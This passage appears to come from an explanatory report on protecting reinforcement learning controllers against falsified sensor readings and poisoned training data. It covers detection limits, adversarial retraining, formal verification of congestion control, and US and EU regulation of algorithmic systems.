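An attacker who intercepts the link between a controller and its equipment can falsify all the readings at once, so that they look normal while the equipment receives harmful commands. Rani and Franceschetti (2026) examine when a reinforcement learning controller can detect this from its learned values alone, in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

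Their attacker first watches the system and learns how it responds to each action, then invents readings that follow the same pattern. The controller checks whether those readings are consistent with what it has learned. After each action a, it calculates:

d = Q(s, a) − r − γV(s′)

Q(s, a) is the long-run reward the controller expects from the action, r is the reward it receives, and V(s′) is the value of the state that seems to follow. Individual values of d vary, but their average should be close to zero for every combination of state and action if the controller's estimates are accurate and the readings are genuine.

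Suppose γ is 0.9 and the controller values an action at 10. If the reward is 1 and the next state is worth 10 on average, d is 10 − 1 − 9 = 0. If the attacker's invented states are worth only 7.5 on average, d becomes 10 − 1 − 6.75 = 2.25, which suggests that something is wrong.

The controller's estimates may also be wrong, so it must not raise the alarm over a small difference. If each estimate could be off by as much as ε, normal operation could produce an average of up to (1 + γ)ε. With ε at 0.5, that is 0.95. The same errors could hide 0.95 of the shift an attacker causes, so detection is guaranteed only if:

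smallest shift caused by the attacker > 2(1 + γ)ε

In the example the limit is 1.9, so the controller would eventually detect a shift of 2.25. If the attacker were active only half the time, the average shift would fall to about 1.13, and detection would no longer be guaranteed. The controller might still detect the attack, because the condition for the guarantee uses the attacker's smallest shift, while the alarm responds to the largest.

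An attacker who watches the system for longer makes smaller mistakes. Four times as much observation roughly halves the error, so the controller must learn more accurately too. Rani and Franceschetti prove that its learning time must grow at least in proportion to the attacker's, whatever detection method it uses. Their own method achieves this proportional growth, but the amount of learning also depends on:

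(1 + γ)² / (1 − γ)³

This factor is about 9 when γ is 0.4 and 3,610 when γ is 0.9, so controllers that plan further ahead may need far more data to get the same protection.

The result assumes that the system has a finite number of states, that its normal behaviour doesn't change after training, and that the controller has access to an upper limit on its own errors. The guarantee applies only after long observation, by which time the equipment might already be damaged.

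Rani and Franceschetti tested the method on a simulated walker with 11 possible positions and a γ of 0.4. As predicted, the learning time needed for detection grew in proportion to the attacker's own. They left neural-network policies to future work, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method would protect a controller with dozens of continuous measurements. In live use, a worn motor or a change in customers' behaviour could shift the average and set off a false alarm.

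### Training against known attacks

Adversarial retraining trains a policy on conditions that previously made it fail. Chen and colleagues used their CCLab system to continue training Orca's existing policy, choosing an adversarial network trace 20% of the time and an ordinary trace otherwise.

| Test traces | Capacity used, before and after | Average queueing delay, before and after |
|---|---|---|
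| Adversarial | 85.49% → 91.66% | 61.5 → 57.8 ms |
| Random | 95.58% → 94.65% | 12.7 → 12.9 ms |
| Ordinary artificial | 94.11% → 95.12% | 14.2 → 21.0 ms |
| Real networks | 83.21% → 83.89% | 29.4 → 30.1 ms |

Retraining made Orca use more capacity on the adversarial trace and reduced its delay. On ordinary artificial traces, however, the delay rose by almost half, which could matter for video calls. Chen and colleagues call the increases moderate.

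The adversarial result also comes from replaying a stored trace. A new adversary trained against the updated policy might find a different weakness, as happened in Gleave's experiments with simulated robots. Retraining a victim against one adversary made it resist that adversary, with only a small loss in performance against normal opponents, but repeating the attack on the retrained victim produced another successful adversary.

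The new adversary won by tripping the victim, whereas the old one had flailed on the ground. Gleave takes this as a sign that the victim had become more robust. Retraining may therefore make attacks harder even if it doesn't eliminate them, but the only way to find out is to attack the retrained policy.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can cover a whole range of inputs at once, rather than trying individual cases as testing does. Yang and colleagues used a verifier to train Canopy, a version of Orca, to follow rules about changing its congestion window. For example, the sender must not enlarge the window if queueing delay has been high for several steps, and must not shrink it if delay has been low.

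Suppose the rule requires the change in the window to be zero or less, and the verifier calculates that high delays could lead to any change from −6 to +2. Three-quarters of that range is acceptable, so the verifier gives a score of 0.75. Training combines this score with the ordinary reward, which pushes the policy towards satisfying the rule for every high delay.

The verifier could fully confirm that Canopy followed the high-delay rule at 50% to 66% of time steps and the low-delay rule at 62% to 71%. Ordinary Orca did much worse on both. Canopy's longest delays were 7% to 78% shorter than Orca's, depending on the network and buffer size, so the extra safety did not require slower service.

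Verification still could not confirm that the policy followed the rules at a third to a half of the steps. The policy may have followed them at those steps anyway, because the verifier's calculated range can be wider than the true one. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training may not produce a policy that satisfies a rule on every input.

A proof also covers only the rule someone has written. Canopy's verifier varies the queueing delay and keeps the other inputs at their observed values, so it doesn't rule out a harmful combination of false readings. It checks one decision at a time, and a series of acceptable decisions can still lead to a bad outcome. It also doesn't check whether a measured delay is genuine. If an attacker makes the delay look high, the policy can follow its rule correctly and still be kept from sending faster.

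### What the rules require

US market-access rules apply to brokers regardless of how their software makes decisions. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, have unreasonable prices or sizes, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must document the controls, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify them.

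The rule was already in force when Knight's system failed. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first enforcement case under it, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The fine was small compared with the loss, so the loss probably gave other brokers a stronger incentive to improve their controls.

These controls address erroneous orders and excessive financial exposure, not how a policy learns. They could stop an RL system from buying billions of dollars of shares by mistake. They probably wouldn't detect one that had learned to pay a cent too much per share, which would cost $10,000 on an order for a million shares. The requirements in the Knight case don't include testing rewards or training data.

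The EU's MiFID II rules on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, also focus mainly on how algorithms behave. Firms must test their algorithms, restrict them when they first go live, monitor trading in real time and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. The tests must show that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and still works in stressed markets. A firm could reasonably include poisoned data in these tests, but the rules do not specifically require firms to test an RL reward.

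NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary. It helps an operator list possible attacks on training data and live inputs, but it doesn't set a test that a system must pass. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and other countries published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control systems. It recommends human oversight and ways to fail safely, which would suit a cooling controller whose sensors might be wrong.

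The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring protection for the learning process. Its high-risk category includes safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble cites fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. A policy that only reduces fan energy might fall outside the category, but that is less clear if its failure could damage equipment or endanger people.

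The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage the quality of their training data and take appropriate measures against data poisoning, tampered pretrained components and misleading inputs. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs will distort its later inputs. These duties were originally set to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to check which date is now in force.

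The Act does not mention rewards in this context. Its provisions on data poisoning would probably cover falsifying rewards in a training log. It is less clear whether they cover a customer steering the rewards through real trips, clicks or trades, because the resulting data would be accurate.
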